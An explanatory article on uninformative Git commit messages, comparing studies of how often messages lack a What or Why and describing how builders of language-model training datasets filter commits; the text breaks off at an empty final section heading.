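# Uninformative commit messages in GitHub data and in commits written by AI models

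## What a commit message contains and how it can fail to inform

A commit message is the note a developer attaches to a change when saving it to a software project's history. Readers commonly expect it to summarize the change (the What) and give the reason for it (the Why). Many messages do neither. Examples such as "Fix bug", "update file" and "wip" (work in progress) are common on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. For a long time, such messages were mostly a nuisance to the people who maintained the code. They now also concern people who build language models, because those models are trained on public repositories and have started to write commit messages.

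### Commits, issues and pull requests

Most projects keep their history with Git, a program that stores versions of a set of files. A *repository* is one project's files and their history. A developer edits some files, chooses which edits to include, and runs a command that records them as a *commit*. Every commit gets a unique ID, or hash, which identifies the changes, when they were made and who made them, according to GitHub's *Commits*. The *diff* of a commit is the list of lines it removed and added. Git can display the diff at any time, so the message does not have to repeat it.

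A commit message is free text with a customary but optional layout. Git's manual recommends a one-line summary of no more than 50 characters, then a blank line, then a fuller description. Git treats everything before the first blank line as the title. Developers often call it the *subject*, because it becomes the subject line when Git turns a commit into an email. The fuller description is the *body*. The message may end with *trailers*, structured lines such as "Signed-off-by: Alice" that software can parse and that mostly record who was involved in the change.

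An *issue* is an entry in a project's tracker, usually a bug report or feature request, with a discussion. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project, with its own title, description and discussion. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence. O'Reilly's *The layout of a pull request* gives the example of a project whose first pull request was number 6 because five issues came before it. A reader therefore can't tell from "#6" alone whether it refers to an issue or a pull request.

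Some references also close the issue they name. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine keywords that do this, the forms of "close", "fix" and "resolve". If a developer writes "Fixes #10" in a pull request's description or in a commit message, GitHub closes issue 10 once the change reaches the repository's default branch, the main line of the code. The keyword has no effect on pull requests that target any other branch. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches*, "Fixes:" introduces the hash and title of the earlier commit that caused the bug, and "Closes:" introduces the web address of the bug report.

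### One fix, five messages

Suppose an online shop charges cards through an outside payment provider. The shop's code waits 30 seconds for an answer and, if none comes, sends the charge again. A developer changes one line in a file named client.py:

```diff
-TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 30
+TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 95
```

Two years later, that developer has left, and customers complain that the checkout page sometimes hangs for a minute and a half. A project maintainer finds the 95 and wants to cut it to 20. Git can show her which commit last changed the line, but how much that helps depends on what the developer wrote in the commit message.

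Git normally refuses to record a commit with an **empty message**. The option that permits it exists mainly for scripts that connect Git to other version control systems. The maintainer still has the diff, the author's name and the date, so she knows who raised the value from 30 and when, but nothing warns her against lowering it.

The message "fix bug" adds only that the author thought 30 was wrong, not merely a bit low. A careful maintainer might pause over that, but she can't tell what the bug was, so she can't test whether it would come back.

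**"Update client.py"** is a default message written by a tool. GitHub's web editor suggests "Add" or "Update" followed by the file name, and uses that message unless the user changes it, as a Jenkins developer noted in a bug report (Beck, in *The default commit message 'Added Jenkinsfile' is confusing*). GitLab has had a similar default, which a user called "as useless as having an empty commit message" in GitLab's *Default value in Web UI leads to useless commit messages*. That is about right here, because Git already lists the files that a commit touches, so the maintainer learns less than she would from "fix bug".

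"Raise payment timeout from 30 to 95 seconds" is a decent subject line because it describes what changed. Someone scanning a few hundred subject lines could find the change without opening a diff. A summary like this saves work when a change spans forty files, but it nearly repeats the diff when the change is one line. The maintainer still doesn't know why anyone would want to wait 95 seconds.

**What and Why.** The developer could instead have written:

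```
Wait 95 seconds for the payment provider

The provider can take up to 90 seconds to respond when a
bank is slow. With the old limit of 30 seconds, checkout
timed out, sent the charge again, and billed some customers
twice.

Closes: #1198
Reported-by: Dana Okafor <dana@example.com>
```

Now the maintainer knows that a limit of 20 seconds would probably bring back the double charges, and she can first check whether the provider is still that slow. She may also notice that the long wait was only a workaround for a deeper fault, which was that the code resent charges that might already have gone through. If she makes resending safe, she can shorten the wait. One reason Hamano gives for writing down the Why, in the Git project's contributor guide *SubmittingPatches*, is that code may not do what its author wanted, and a record of the intention lets somebody else repair it. Hamano adds that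 authors often discover their own bugs while writing the message.

### How a pull request title becomes a subject line

The main history often holds a different message from the one the developer typed. A pull request may contain a dozen commits, several of them called "wip", and many projects prefer not to keep them all. GitHub therefore offers *squash merging*, which combines a pull request's commits into one new commit on the main branch and drafts a message for it. According to GitHub's *About pull request merges*, if the pull request has several commits, the default subject is the pull request's title followed by its number, and the default body lists the old commit messages in date order. If it has only one commit, the default subject is that commit's title followed by the pull request's number.

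If the payment fix arrived as pull request 1204, its subject in the main history would read "Wait 95 seconds for the payment provider (#1204)". The suffix does not point to the bug report, which is still #1198. In projects that always squash, almost every subject ends with a pull request number. For example, tenthirtyam's *Squash and Merge* (2026) reproduces a log in which "fix: broken image path in post header (#51)" is followed by lines ending in "(#50)" and "(#49)".

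Whoever merges a pull request can edit the default commit message, and maintainers can change its format. The settings in GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) include the pull request's title alone and the title with its description. Developers often explain in the description why they made a change, so a project that keeps only titles in its commit messages leaves that explanation on GitHub's website, outside the repository.

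When a developer opens a pull request with a single commit, GitHub fills in the title and description from that commit's message, so vague wording carries over. Someone who types "fix bug" and accepts every default ends up with "fix bug (#1204)" in the commit history. Readers can follow the number to the discussion on GitHub, but not if they have only a copy of the repository, because Git copies the commits but not the pull requests.

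### Terse, boilerplate and low-information messages

Length is a poor guide to how informative a commit message is. A *terse* message has few words. A *boilerplate* message is one that a person, tool or model produced by filling in a fixed pattern. Readers learn little from a *low-information* message about What or Why beyond what the diff or the file name already shows. "Update client.py" fits all three descriptions, which is probably why people confuse them.

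A commit message can omit the reason for a change and still be adequate. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ask for both What changed and Why, yet they accept "fix typo a->an" because nobody needs to be told why a typo should be fixed. They also accept "prepare version 2.8.1", which follows a pattern that hardly varies between releases, because the reason for updating a version number is common knowledge within a project.

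Boilerplate can also be false, which is worse than being empty. Beck's complaint was about an editor for Jenkins, a tool that automates building and testing software. The editor's default message was "Added Jenkinsfile" even when the user had only updated an existing Jenkinsfile.

A long message can be as uninformative as a short one. The developer of the payment fix might have written: "This commit improves the payment client. It updates a configuration value to make the system more reliable and maintainable, and brings the module into line with best practice." This message is fluent and nearly thirty words long, but it doesn't mention the timeout. A squashed commit whose body lists "wip", "fix tests" and "wip again" over fifteen lines is no more informative.

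Tian and colleagues looked closely at 65 messages from five Java projects that had neither What nor Why, and sorted them into five patterns:

- a single word, such as "Polish"
- the bare fact that something changed, as in "Loader changes"
- the rough extent of the change and nothing else, as in "minor changes in test"
- a repetition of what the diff makes obvious, such as "Add" and a file name
- something irrelevant, for which their example is "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin"

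The last of these is longer than "fix typo a->an" and a good deal less useful.

A message like "Fixes #1198" is harder to classify because it contains almost no information itself, but the linked issue may explain the change in full. Tian and colleagues report that developers disagree about such messages. Some see the link as a convenient way to give the full rationale, while others expect links to stop working, which would make the explanation unavailable.

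### Who reads the messages later

The first reader is usually a reviewer, who has the discussion at hand and arguably needs the message least. The Linux kernel documentation lists more readers: maintainers deciding whether to accept a patch, distributors deciding whether to apply it to an older version, "bug hunters" who suspect it caused their problem, and users curious about what changed. The Git project gives similar advice in a stock reply to contributors, *the structure of a log message*. Git contributors write primarily for future readers of the log who know nothing about the review.

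People who trace bugs depend on commit messages. Git's bisect command helps them find the commit that broke something. The user tests a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discards the half of the history that cannot contain the fault, and repeats until one commit remains. If its author has left, the user may have only the diff and the message to explain the change.

*On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) maps 97 studies, published between 2004 and May 2025, that use commit messages in work on bugs and their repair. Forty of the studies try to predict or locate bugs, and another 18 look for security patches, including fixes that developers made without announcing them. Most of the studies (78) combine messages with the code changes, which suggests that researchers don't trust the messages alone. Several of the bug studies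 found that short or noisy messages made a model's predictions worse, and complaints about missing detail recur across the collection.

People who build training data for language models are a more recent audience for commit messages, with different needs. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In *pretraining*, developers have the model make predictions on a very large body of text, usually including a lot of code, and adjust its internal numbers after each batch to make the actual continuation more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, often pairs of an input and the desired output.

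A commit's diff can serve as an input and its message as the matching output with almost no extra work, and GitHub holds an immense supply of both. Researchers call the task of producing the message from the diff *commit message generation*. Tian and colleagues warn that the people who built such generators mostly removed trivial messages from their data and ignored the quality of the rest.

Training a model on the payment fix's diff paired with "fix bug" makes it slightly more likely to produce a phrase that would fit thousands of other diffs just as well. The fifth message is a much better training example, but the diff doesn't contain the provider's 90 seconds, the double charges, the issue number, or the "(#1204)" that GitHub appended at the merge. A model that has only the diff cannot work out any of these details, so it has to omit them or make them up.

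## How researchers judge messages and how many fall short

Researchers define a poor commit message in very different ways. Some count words. Others read each message to see whether it explains what changed and why, check it against a style guide, or search it for technical vocabulary. Their estimates of the share of messages that fall short range from 3% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from the definitions, and much of the rest comes from the choice of projects.

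### Sorting messages by What and Why

Several later studies take their definition of a good message from Tian and colleagues, who studied what developers expect before judging any messages. They reviewed 46 academic papers and the top 50 Google results for "good commit message", and surveyed 30 developers who had each made more than ten commits to the projects under study. About 93% of the developers wanted a message to say both what changed and why.

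Tian and colleagues chose five Java projects from the 100 with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub: Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit 4 and Retrofit. They wanted projects with at least some good messages, so the sample favors projects with better messages than most on GitHub. By February 2021 the five projects had 41,886 commits with messages in English. Before judging any messages, the researchers discarded the three in ten that tools had written, such as merge notices and bot commits, which left 29,348.

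From the rest, the researchers drew 1,649 messages by 339 developers. Sampling each of the five projects separately, with a margin of error of five percentage points for each, would require exactly that many messages, including 377 of Spring Boot's 21,169 and 283 of Retrofit's 1,078. If they sampled this way, a Retrofit message was about fifteen times as likely to be selected as a Spring Boot message. The results would then describe the average project of the five better than the average message.

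Two of the researchers separately labeled every message as having both Why and What, no Why, no What, or neither. While labeling, they dropped 52 commits that bundled several changes, which left 1,597 messages. They disagreed on 66 and settled those in meetings. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.91.

Outsiders agreed with the researchers somewhat less. Tian and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 958 experienced contributors to popular Java projects, and the 30 who gave valid answers labeled four messages each. 102 of the 120 labels matched the researchers' own. With so few replies, this is only a rough check, but it suggests that about one label in seven is open to dispute.

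In the sample, 56% of messages had both a summary and a reason. Another 28% lacked only the reason, 12% lacked only the summary, and 4% lacked both, so 44% were incomplete. The share of good messages ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

The 44% would have been higher under stricter rules, because Tian and colleagues let messages omit an obvious reason and accepted a link to an issue or pull request as a Why. They read 271 good messages more closely. In 19 of them, the only reason was a link. Another 49 gave no reason because the commits were routine, such as adding tests, correcting typos, changing text files like a README or tidying code. The other 203, or 75%, gave a reason in words. If the same share holds for all the good messages in the sample, only about 42% of all messages give a What and spell out a Why, and 58% fall short.

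### Training a classifier on the labels

Tian and colleagues also used their labels to train the *C-Good classifier*, a model that predicts whether a message contains both What and Why. They first replaced links, file names and method names with placeholders that kept only the type, such as "issue link". BERT, an early language model, then turned the text into numbers for a smaller neural network. C-Good combines two such networks. C-Why was trained to detect a missing reason, and C-What was trained to detect a missing summary.

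They tested the classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the messages into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. C-Why was right 84.7% of the time, C-What 91.0% and C-Good 75.9%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because some messages can be classified correctly by giving the same answer every time. About 84% of the messages have a What, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right about 84% of the time, and C-What failed to identify more than a third of the messages that lacked one. Calling every message good would be right 56% of the time, so C-Good's score is a moderate improvement.

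For cleaning a dataset, C-Good's precision and recall matter more. According to the human labels, 81.6% of the messages it accepted were good, and it accepted 74.0% of all the good ones. Filtering with it would therefore raise the share of good messages from 56% to about 82%, but it would also discard about a quarter of the good ones.

Both figures come from messages in the same five projects that supplied the training data, so C-Good may have learned those projects' habits. The placeholders also limit C-Good, which can detect that a message has an issue link but has no access to the issue.

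### A stricter standard

Faragó, Färber and Petrov (2023), in *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning*, think this standard is much too easy to meet. They say Tian and colleagues counted a message as giving a reason if it contained an issue or pull request link, as about 40% of all messages do, or the word "fix", as about 30% do. The word "fix" shows that something was wrong, but not what. They also object to leaving out messages with automatically generated parts, such as a pull request number, since such messages can be as poor as any others. And they doubt that five well-maintained Java projects, all related to web communication, can represent the rest of GitHub.

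The objection about links is fair, but it changes the result less than the 40% suggests, since few of the good messages relied on a link alone. The objection about "fix" is harder to assess. Tian and colleagues describe reading messages by hand, not matching words, and their written criteria don't single out "fix". But they accepted a message that begins "Fix concurrent problem of zookeeper" as stating its purpose. Faragó and colleagues would want to know how the software behaved before the fix and what was wrong with that.

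Their own standard is a blog article of 2014 by the developer Chris Beams, *How to Write a Git Commit Message*. They found it cited in about 10% of the repositories that have written rules for contributors, more than any other guide. Beams gives seven rules:

1. Put a blank line between subject and body.
2. Keep the subject to 50 characters.
3. Start the subject with a capital letter.
4. Leave out the period at the end of the subject.
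5. Write the subject in the imperative ("Fix", not "Fixed").
6. Wrap the body at 72 characters.
7. Explain what changed and why, and leave the how to the code.

Only rule 7 concerns content. Faragó and colleagues interpret it strictly, requiring a message to supply all the context a reader needs, but they are more lenient with simple changes. "Fix linter errors" passes (a linter is a program that flags suspicious or untidy code). "Fix Sass + CSS Modules (#3186)" fails because a reader can't tell what was broken.

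Their checker applies the rules from easiest to hardest and stops at the first problem. Ordinary code checks the formatting rules (all except 5 and 7), and then a language model checks rule 5, which requires the imperative. Two more models look for documentation changes and trivial version updates. If either finds one, the checker recommends following the project's own conventions and stops. Each remaining message gets a score from 1 to 4 on rule 7, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a violation.

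To train the last model, five developers with at least eight years in industry scored messages by hand, which they found difficult. When all five scored the same messages, their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 at first and reached 0.72 only after long discussions. When they later worked in pairs without discussion, it was 0.63. This is well below Tian's 0.91, probably because it is harder to judge whether a message gives enough context than whether it gives a reason. More of the disagreements were over shorter messages.

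Faragó and colleagues then dropped every message that the raters disagreed on or felt unsure about, which left 808 messages from 427 repositories. The model reached an F1 score of 82.9% at finding poor messages in this set. F1 combines the share of poor messages that were found with the share of flagged messages that were poor. The model would probably do worse on ordinary messages, because the test also excluded the doubtful ones.

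They also ran Tian's classifier on their own data, where its F1 score for poor messages fell from 73.9% to 61.5%. They conclude that the classifier doesn't work outside popular Java projects. That may well be true, but part of the fall must come from training the classifier on one team's definition of a good message and testing it on another's.

### What the 90% consists of

Faragó and colleagues ran their checker on 5,000 random commit messages from GitHub. It rated 90% of all the messages as low quality, including 55% for missing context. The checker reports only the first problem it finds, so the other 35 percentage points come from the formatting and imperative rules. Nearly two in five of the low ratings therefore reflect only layout or grammar.

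Those rules don't measure usefulness very well. "Fix bug" satisfies all six and lacks only context. "fix typo a->an", which Tian and colleagues accepted, breaks one because its f is lower-case. "Raise payment timeout from 30 to 95 seconds" has 43 characters, but if GitHub appends "(#1204)" in a squash merge, the subject grows to 51 and breaks rule 2.

However, the checker never tested the context of messages it rejected for their form, and many of those must have lacked context too. Of the 65% that passed the first two tests, at least five in six failed on context. So if one accepts the strict reading of rule 7 and trusts the model, 55% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how many messages lack context.

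The 5,000 "random" messages probably came only from popular GitHub projects. Faragó and colleagues had collected the latest 100 commits from each of 1,700 repositories, the 100 most-starred in each of 17 programming languages. They refer back to the 90% result when they call this collection "highly skewed" toward low quality, which suggests that the 5,000 messages came from it. If so, the sample excludes GitHub's millions of homework folders and abandoned experiments.

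The checker put only 3% of Linux kernel messages in the missing-context group. Kernel developers do write unusually full messages, but the true share missing context may be higher. Their guide allows 75 characters for a subject line, so a checker with a 50-character limit would reject many kernel messages for length without testing their context. Faragó and colleagues mention that the limit is easy to change, but not whether they changed it for this comparison.

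They also ran the checker on 2,521 messages that other researchers had used to test a message generator after removing the obviously bad ones. It still rated 85% as low quality, 48% for missing context.

### What a link is worth

Li and Ahmed (2023), in *Commit Message Matters*, kept the What and Why standard but examined the content of the links. They found several quality problems that could keep a linked issue or pull request from supplying the Why. They then trained a classifier on both the messages and the linked content, and its F1 score was 12% better than that of the best earlier classifiers. This is better evidence than the argument over whether links should count in principle, because it suggests that only some links explain a change and that a classifier can partly identify them.

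Faragó and colleagues report similar problems in their data. Many links to pull requests and issues were dead, some led to issues with no useful text, and others led to issues where the relevant fact was deep in a long discussion or behind another link.

Links are common in commit messages. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 million links in commit messages*, collected 18.2 million of them from 23,110 GitHub repositories. They did the study because earlier research had found that links in code comments tend to decay. A researcher who labels a message like "Fixes #1198" only once would miss any later decay.

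### Counting words

*Boa* (Dyer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) presented a programming language for querying hundreds of thousands of software projects at once. This work produced the oldest and most familiar figures on commit messages, which researchers still repeat. In Tian's version, about 14% of the messages in more than 23,000 open-source projects were empty, 66% had only a few words, and 10% contained normal descriptive English sentences.

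Cortés-Coy, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, in *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes*, describe the 66% of messages with "a few words" as having one to fifteen words, compared with 15 to 20 in a typical English sentence. That group would include both "fix bug" and "Raise payment timeout from 30 to 95 seconds", which has eight words. The count shows that developers write short messages but doesn't measure their quality.

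The projects were written in Java and hosted on SourceForge, an older site. Git normally refuses an empty message, so the 14% probably doesn't apply to GitHub.

Cortés-Coy and colleagues mention a second early count, by Maalej and Happel, who collected more than 600,000 commit messages and personal work notes and removed the 10% that were empty, had fewer than two words or made no sense. This share is much smaller than the share with fewer than fifteen words because the test is much less strict.

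### Messages about security fixes

When the message on a commit that fixes a security hole is vague, people who run the software may not realize that they need the update. In *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, Islam and Zacchiroli (2026) studied 50,673 security fixes from June 1999 to October 2025. They repeated a 2023 study by Reis and colleagues without its data or code, working only from its description and some advice by email on its word lists.

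The researchers took links to patches from two public vulnerability databases and looked up the commit messages in Software Heritage, a large archive of source code. They then removed duplicates, bot commits and messages in other languages.

A program searched each message for six kinds of term: a vulnerability's identifier, the type of weakness, its severity, a security expression such as "command injection", an action such as "fix", and a word for a flaw such as "bug". The scale has six levels, from Very Poor for a message with none of these terms to Excellent for a message with all six.

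None of the 50,673 messages was rated Excellent. On GitHub, 59% were rated Poor or Very Poor, compared with 22% on other hosts such as GitLab and the kernel's server. For the period that Reis and colleagues had covered, the GitHub figure was 56% in the replication and 57% in the original study, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's data or code.

Among commits with a known ecosystem, 19% of Linux messages were rated Poor or Very Poor, compared with 59% for npm (the main collection of JavaScript packages) and 64% for Go. Faragó and colleagues saw a similar pattern using a different method and mostly ordinary commits. Projects written mainly in C averaged 3.34 out of 4 on context, JavaScript projects 2.68 and TypeScript projects 2.37.

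Some projects follow Conventional Commits, a convention under which the subject starts with a type such as "fix:" or "feat:". Islam and Zacchiroli were surprised to find that 54% of the 1,850 messages in this form were Poor or Very Poor, compared with 39% of the others. They conclude that the convention alone doesn't make messages informative, which seems right. It is less clear that messages in this form are worse than others from the same source. The other group includes kernel-style messages from outside GitHub, which score well, while across GitHub as a whole 59% of messages are Poor or Very Poor. If most of the 1,850 came from GitHub, they were slightly better than the GitHub average.

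### The figures side by side

| Study and year | Population | Unit and number | What counts as falling short | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer and colleagues, 2013 | Java projects on SourceForge | messages in over 23,000 projects | empty | 14% |
| Same | same | same | one to fifteen words | 66% |
| Tian and colleagues, 2022 | five popular Java projects on GitHub, without bot commits | 1,597 messages | no What or no Why; obvious reasons excused, links accepted | 44% (18% to 58% by project) |
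| Faragó and colleagues, 2023 | GitHub, probably popular repositories in 17 languages | 5,000 messages | breaks any of Beams's seven rules | 90% |
| Same | same | same | passes the rules of form, lacks context | 55% |
| Same | Linux kernel | kernel commit messages | passes the rules of form, lacks context | 3% |
| Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026 | security fixes on GitHub | 24,764 distinct messages | Poor or Very Poor in security terms | 59% |
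| Same | security fixes on other hosts | 25,909 distinct messages | Poor or Very Poor in security terms | 22% |

The rows measure different properties, so averaging the last column would not show that about half of all commit messages are bad. The message "fix bug", for example, fares differently on each test. Dyer would count it as short. Tian's readers would most likely find neither a What nor a Why in it. Faragó's checker would reject it for the lower-case "f" before reaching its main fault, the lack of information. The security scale would rate it Medium, higher than 59% of the security messages on GitHub, because "fix" counts as an action and "bug" as a flaw.

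The samples can't be combined either. Tian and colleagues took similar numbers of messages from projects of very different sizes, Faragó and colleagues took equal numbers of repositories per language, and Islam and Zacchiroli counted each repeated message only once. A figure for GitHub as a whole would require a random sample of all its commits and a single definition, and none of these studies had both.

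Nobody seems to have published a count of exact strings such as "fix bug", "update file" or GitHub's default "Update README.md", even though this would take less judgment than any of the other methods. Alali and colleagues came fairly close by counting words in the messages of nine open-source systems. According to a summary by Cortés-Coy and colleagues, the ten most frequent words included "fix", "add", "test", "bug" and "patch". "File" with "fix" and "file" with "update" were among the most common combinations. Many good messages also start with "fix", so word counts can't be used to tell how many messages consist only of "fix bug".

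In Tian's sample from five busy Java projects, only 4% of messages, of whatever pattern, had neither What nor Why, which sets a loose upper limit on how common such strings are there. "Update README.md", the message people most often call useless, might pass both of the main tests. Tian and colleagues excused missing reasons for changes to text files, so it might not be in the 4%, and Faragó's checker would probably treat it as a documentation change and leave it out of the 90%.

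### Whether messages are getting worse

Li and Ahmed report that the overall quality of commit messages falls over time, although developers believe their messages are getting better. An older study of five projects by Agrawal and colleagues, which Tian and colleagues cite, also found a decline, using measures such as the number of distinct messages.

Islam and Zacchiroli found that the quality of security commit messages on GitHub declined. Subtracting the messages up to August 2022 from their full set allows a sharper comparison than the one they make. Of the earlier messages, 56% were Poor or Very Poor, compared with 63% of the 9,940 later ones. Some of that rise could come from a change in which projects get their vulnerabilities recorded, since npm and Linux differ so much.

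Faragó and colleagues, by contrast, found that context scores stayed roughly constant over time in 482 repositories with about 4.1 million commits. Repositories with better messages also tended to last longer (a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They suggest that good messages may help a project survive, but it is just as possible that people write better messages for projects they expect to last.

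The decline within projects that Li and Ahmed describe could have several causes. Early commits introduce whole features, which give developers more to describe, while later ones are often small repairs. Developers may also move their explanations into pull requests as a project grows. There is moderately good evidence for a decline, but little evidence about its cause.

### Why developers write little

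Tian and colleagues and *Optimization is Better than Generation* (Li, Faragó and colleagues, 2025) give the usual explanation for uninformative messages, which is that developers lack time and motivation. Cortés-Coy and colleagues add that, because of interruptions, a developer may forget parts of a change before committing it, and that reconstructing a change spread over many files takes effort.

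Faragó and colleagues estimated each developer's experience from the time since their first GitHub commit and from their number of commits, and found almost no correlation with the quality of context (below 0.1). Quality differed far more between employers. Repositories owned by Uber averaged 3.92 out of 4, Apple's 3.56 and Microsoft's 2.68. A company's public repositories aren't a random selection of its work, but the differences suggest that people write what their colleagues expect of them.

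Commit messages can reasonably omit the reason for some changes, such as typo fixes. Among the good messages that Tian and colleagues read closely, 34% of those for changes that only improved readability or tidied the code omitted the reason, compared with 12% of those for bug fixes.

Other developers keep the explanation in the issue tracker and see no point in writing it twice. Faragó and colleagues reply that the commit history doesn't depend on any particular tracker, that it is closer to the code, and that every commit has exactly one message but often doesn't match a single issue. These are good reasons to copy the essential sentence into the message, but they don't show that developers who rely on the tracker are careless. A team that keeps its tracker in order may lose little by leaving the explanation there.

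Developers can also keep the message for a security fix vague on purpose, because describing the vulnerability helps attackers as well as users. Islam and Zacchiroli advise against concealing the nature of a vulnerability in the message, which implies that some developers do. A few of the Poor ratings may therefore reflect caution.

Finally, some people don't know what to write. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) describes putting guidance in the version control tool about what a good message contains. The students' messages improved with little training. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because two authors judged the messages together by Tian's criteria and found many too short to classify with confidence. Professional developers might also ignore such a prompt after a week.

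### Whether poor messages cause bugs

A vague message plainly costs its readers time, but it is much harder to establish that vague messages lead to more bugs.

The detail in a commit message does seem to be related to whether the commit introduces defects. Barnett, Gathuru and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Commit Message Detail and Defect Proneness in Java Projects*, built models to predict which commits in 342 GitHub repositories would introduce defects. Adding the length of the message and a measure of its content borrowed from spam filters significantly improved the models' explanatory power in 43% to 80% of the repositories.

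But developers normally write the message after the code, so a poor message can't have put a bug into its own commit. At most, the author missed a chance to find one, if Hamano is right that authors discover bugs while explaining their changes. Hurry alone would produce the same pattern, since rushed developers make more mistakes and also write messages like "wip".

*Judging a commit by its cover* (2016) found that, across more than 120,000 commits, how unusual a message was correlated with whether the project's automatic build succeeded or failed. The study measured unusualness by how badly a simple language model predicted the message's words. Tian and colleagues summarize the result as a warning sign, with unusual messages going along with failed builds. The result has little bearing on "fix bug", because that message is very common.

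Li and Ahmed's evidence is more relevant because it concerns what happens after the message is written. They conclude that message quality affects how prone software is to defects. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) reports their finding that low-quality or inconsistent messages are about 1.5 times more likely to precede changes that introduce bugs. The messages come before the bugs, as a causal effect would require, and a developer who misunderstands an earlier change may break it. But difficult code could explain both the poor messages and the bugs, because it is hard to describe and to change safely.

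Faragó and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, with better context going with slightly more bugs in their 4.1 million commits. They suspect the way the bugs were counted, with good reason. The usual method finds fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug", then uses Git to trace the repaired lines back to the commit that last changed them. It finds no bugs if a team labels everything "wip", so teams that label their fixes clearly appear to have more bugs. Any study that finds bugs through commit messages has this problem.

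Li, Faragó and colleagues nevertheless write that well-written messages "can reduce software defect proneness". Their paper brings together researchers from both earlier teams, one of which had found the opposite correlation, so the existing evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The claim may be true, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving a prompt like the students' to some teams and not to others, then counting later bugs from test failures or user reports rather than from the messages.

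## How dataset builders filter commit messages

People who build training data from commits usually throw most of them away. They can't read millions of messages, so they write automatic rules, such as a minimum length or a list of banned phrases. These rules mostly test a message's form rather than its content.

Dataset builders use commits to train models that write commit messages and models that write code. A model that writes code is often given the message as an instruction and trained to produce the edited code. "Fix bug" is a bad example for a model learning to write messages, and it is nearly impossible to follow as an instruction.

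### From 23 million commits to 1.7 million

Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo (2024) built *CommitBench*, a dataset for commit message generation, and published a count for most of their filters. They collected 23,284,371 commits from GitHub repositories that at least one other project used and that had an MIT license, which permits redistribution. The filters kept 1,664,590 of these commits, or 7.1%. The table gives lengths in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model splits text into.

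| Filter | Commits affected | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|
| Diff over 512 tokens | 13,296,820 | 57.1% |
| Fewer than half the files in PHP, Ruby, Go, JavaScript, Python or Java | 11,252,158 | 48.3% |
| Message under 8 tokens | 8,070,122 | 34.7% |
| Binary files, such as images | 4,026,669 | 17.3% |
| Bot commits | 807,335 | 3.5% |
| Message over 128 tokens | 783,232 | 3.4% |
| Trivial messages | 270,330 | 1.2% |
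| Message not in English | 193,695 | 0.8% |
| Reverts | 65,868 | 0.3% |
| Left after all filters | 1,664,590 | 7.1% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one commit can fail several tests. The first two filters in the table look only at the code, not the message, and together they remove 16.7 million commits, or 72% of the total. Of these, 7,809,633 fail both filters. About a quarter of the 6.5 million commits that pass both also pass the remaining filters.

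### Merges, reverts and bots

A merge commit joins two lines of development and normally adds no code of its own. It has two parents (the commits that come directly before it), so Schall and colleagues kept only commits with one parent. Other builders filter by the wording of the message. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, dropped every message that starts with "merge". That rule would also discard "Merge duplicate customer records before billing", which describes an ordinary edit.

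Git writes a standard message when a developer reverts, or undoes, an earlier commit. Most dataset builders drop these messages because they are generated automatically. But a developer can add the reason for the revert below Git's text, and the filter discards that reason too.

To find bots, Schall and colleagues searched for "bot" in the names and email addresses attached to each commit, which they admit misses some automated accounts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CommitSuite*, searched for "bot", "b0t" and "robert", which presumably also removed developers named Robert. Eliseeva, Golubev and colleagues (2023), in *From Commit Message Generation to History-Aware Commit Message Completion*, combined lists of known bots with a search for names ending in "bot", which would also match surnames such as Talbot. They identified 902 bots among 603,000 authors, but those accounts had made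 165,800 commits, about 184 each.

### Length and trivial patterns

Schall and colleagues removed messages under eight tokens because messages that short usually contain too little information about what changed and why. The median message in their collection had 11 tokens, and a quarter had six or fewer, so the rule removed between a quarter and half of the messages.

They also removed "trivial" messages, which they defined by five patterns:

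- "update changelog", with or without a version number
- "prepare version", with or without a version number
- "bump version", with or without a version number
- "modify makefile"
- "update submodule" and anything after it

The trivial filter targets boilerplate and does not match "Fix bug", "wip" or "Update client.py". The minimum length rule removes these messages because they are too short. "Fix bug", for example, has only two or three tokens. Without that rule, the most familiar useless messages would all have entered the dataset.

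The trivial filter also removes messages that a reader would accept, such as "prepare version 2.8.1", which Tian and colleagues considered adequate. Both judgments are reasonable, because a message can be adequate while thousands of near-copies of it add little to a model's training. The last pattern is harder to defend because it would delete "update submodule parser to stop crashes on empty files", which gives a good reason for the change.

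Other builders use different minimum lengths. The ApacheCM dataset in *CoRaCMG* (2025) contains messages of 5 to 50 words, and *CoCoRerank* (Jia, Du and Li, 2026) kept subject lines of 4 to 63 tokens. An uninformative message such as "Fix the bug that we found last week" passes all three length filters.

### Verb first, object second

Some builders also require a message to start with a verb and its direct object. This rule accepts "refactor code" and rejects "minor refactoring", although neither is very informative. Jiang, Armaly and McMillan used it in 2017 for what became the most widely used dataset in the field, but the dataset still contained bot and trivial messages.

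"Fix bug" satisfies the verb-object rule. For the datasets that use this rule, Eliseeva and colleagues list a maximum message length of 30 tokens but no minimum, so neither rule would exclude "fix bug".

The rule also discards a lot of data. Eliseeva and colleagues calculated that it would remove 64% of the commits in their dataset. Schall and colleagues did not use it, but Jia and colleagues still applied it in 2026.

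### Language, duplicates and masking

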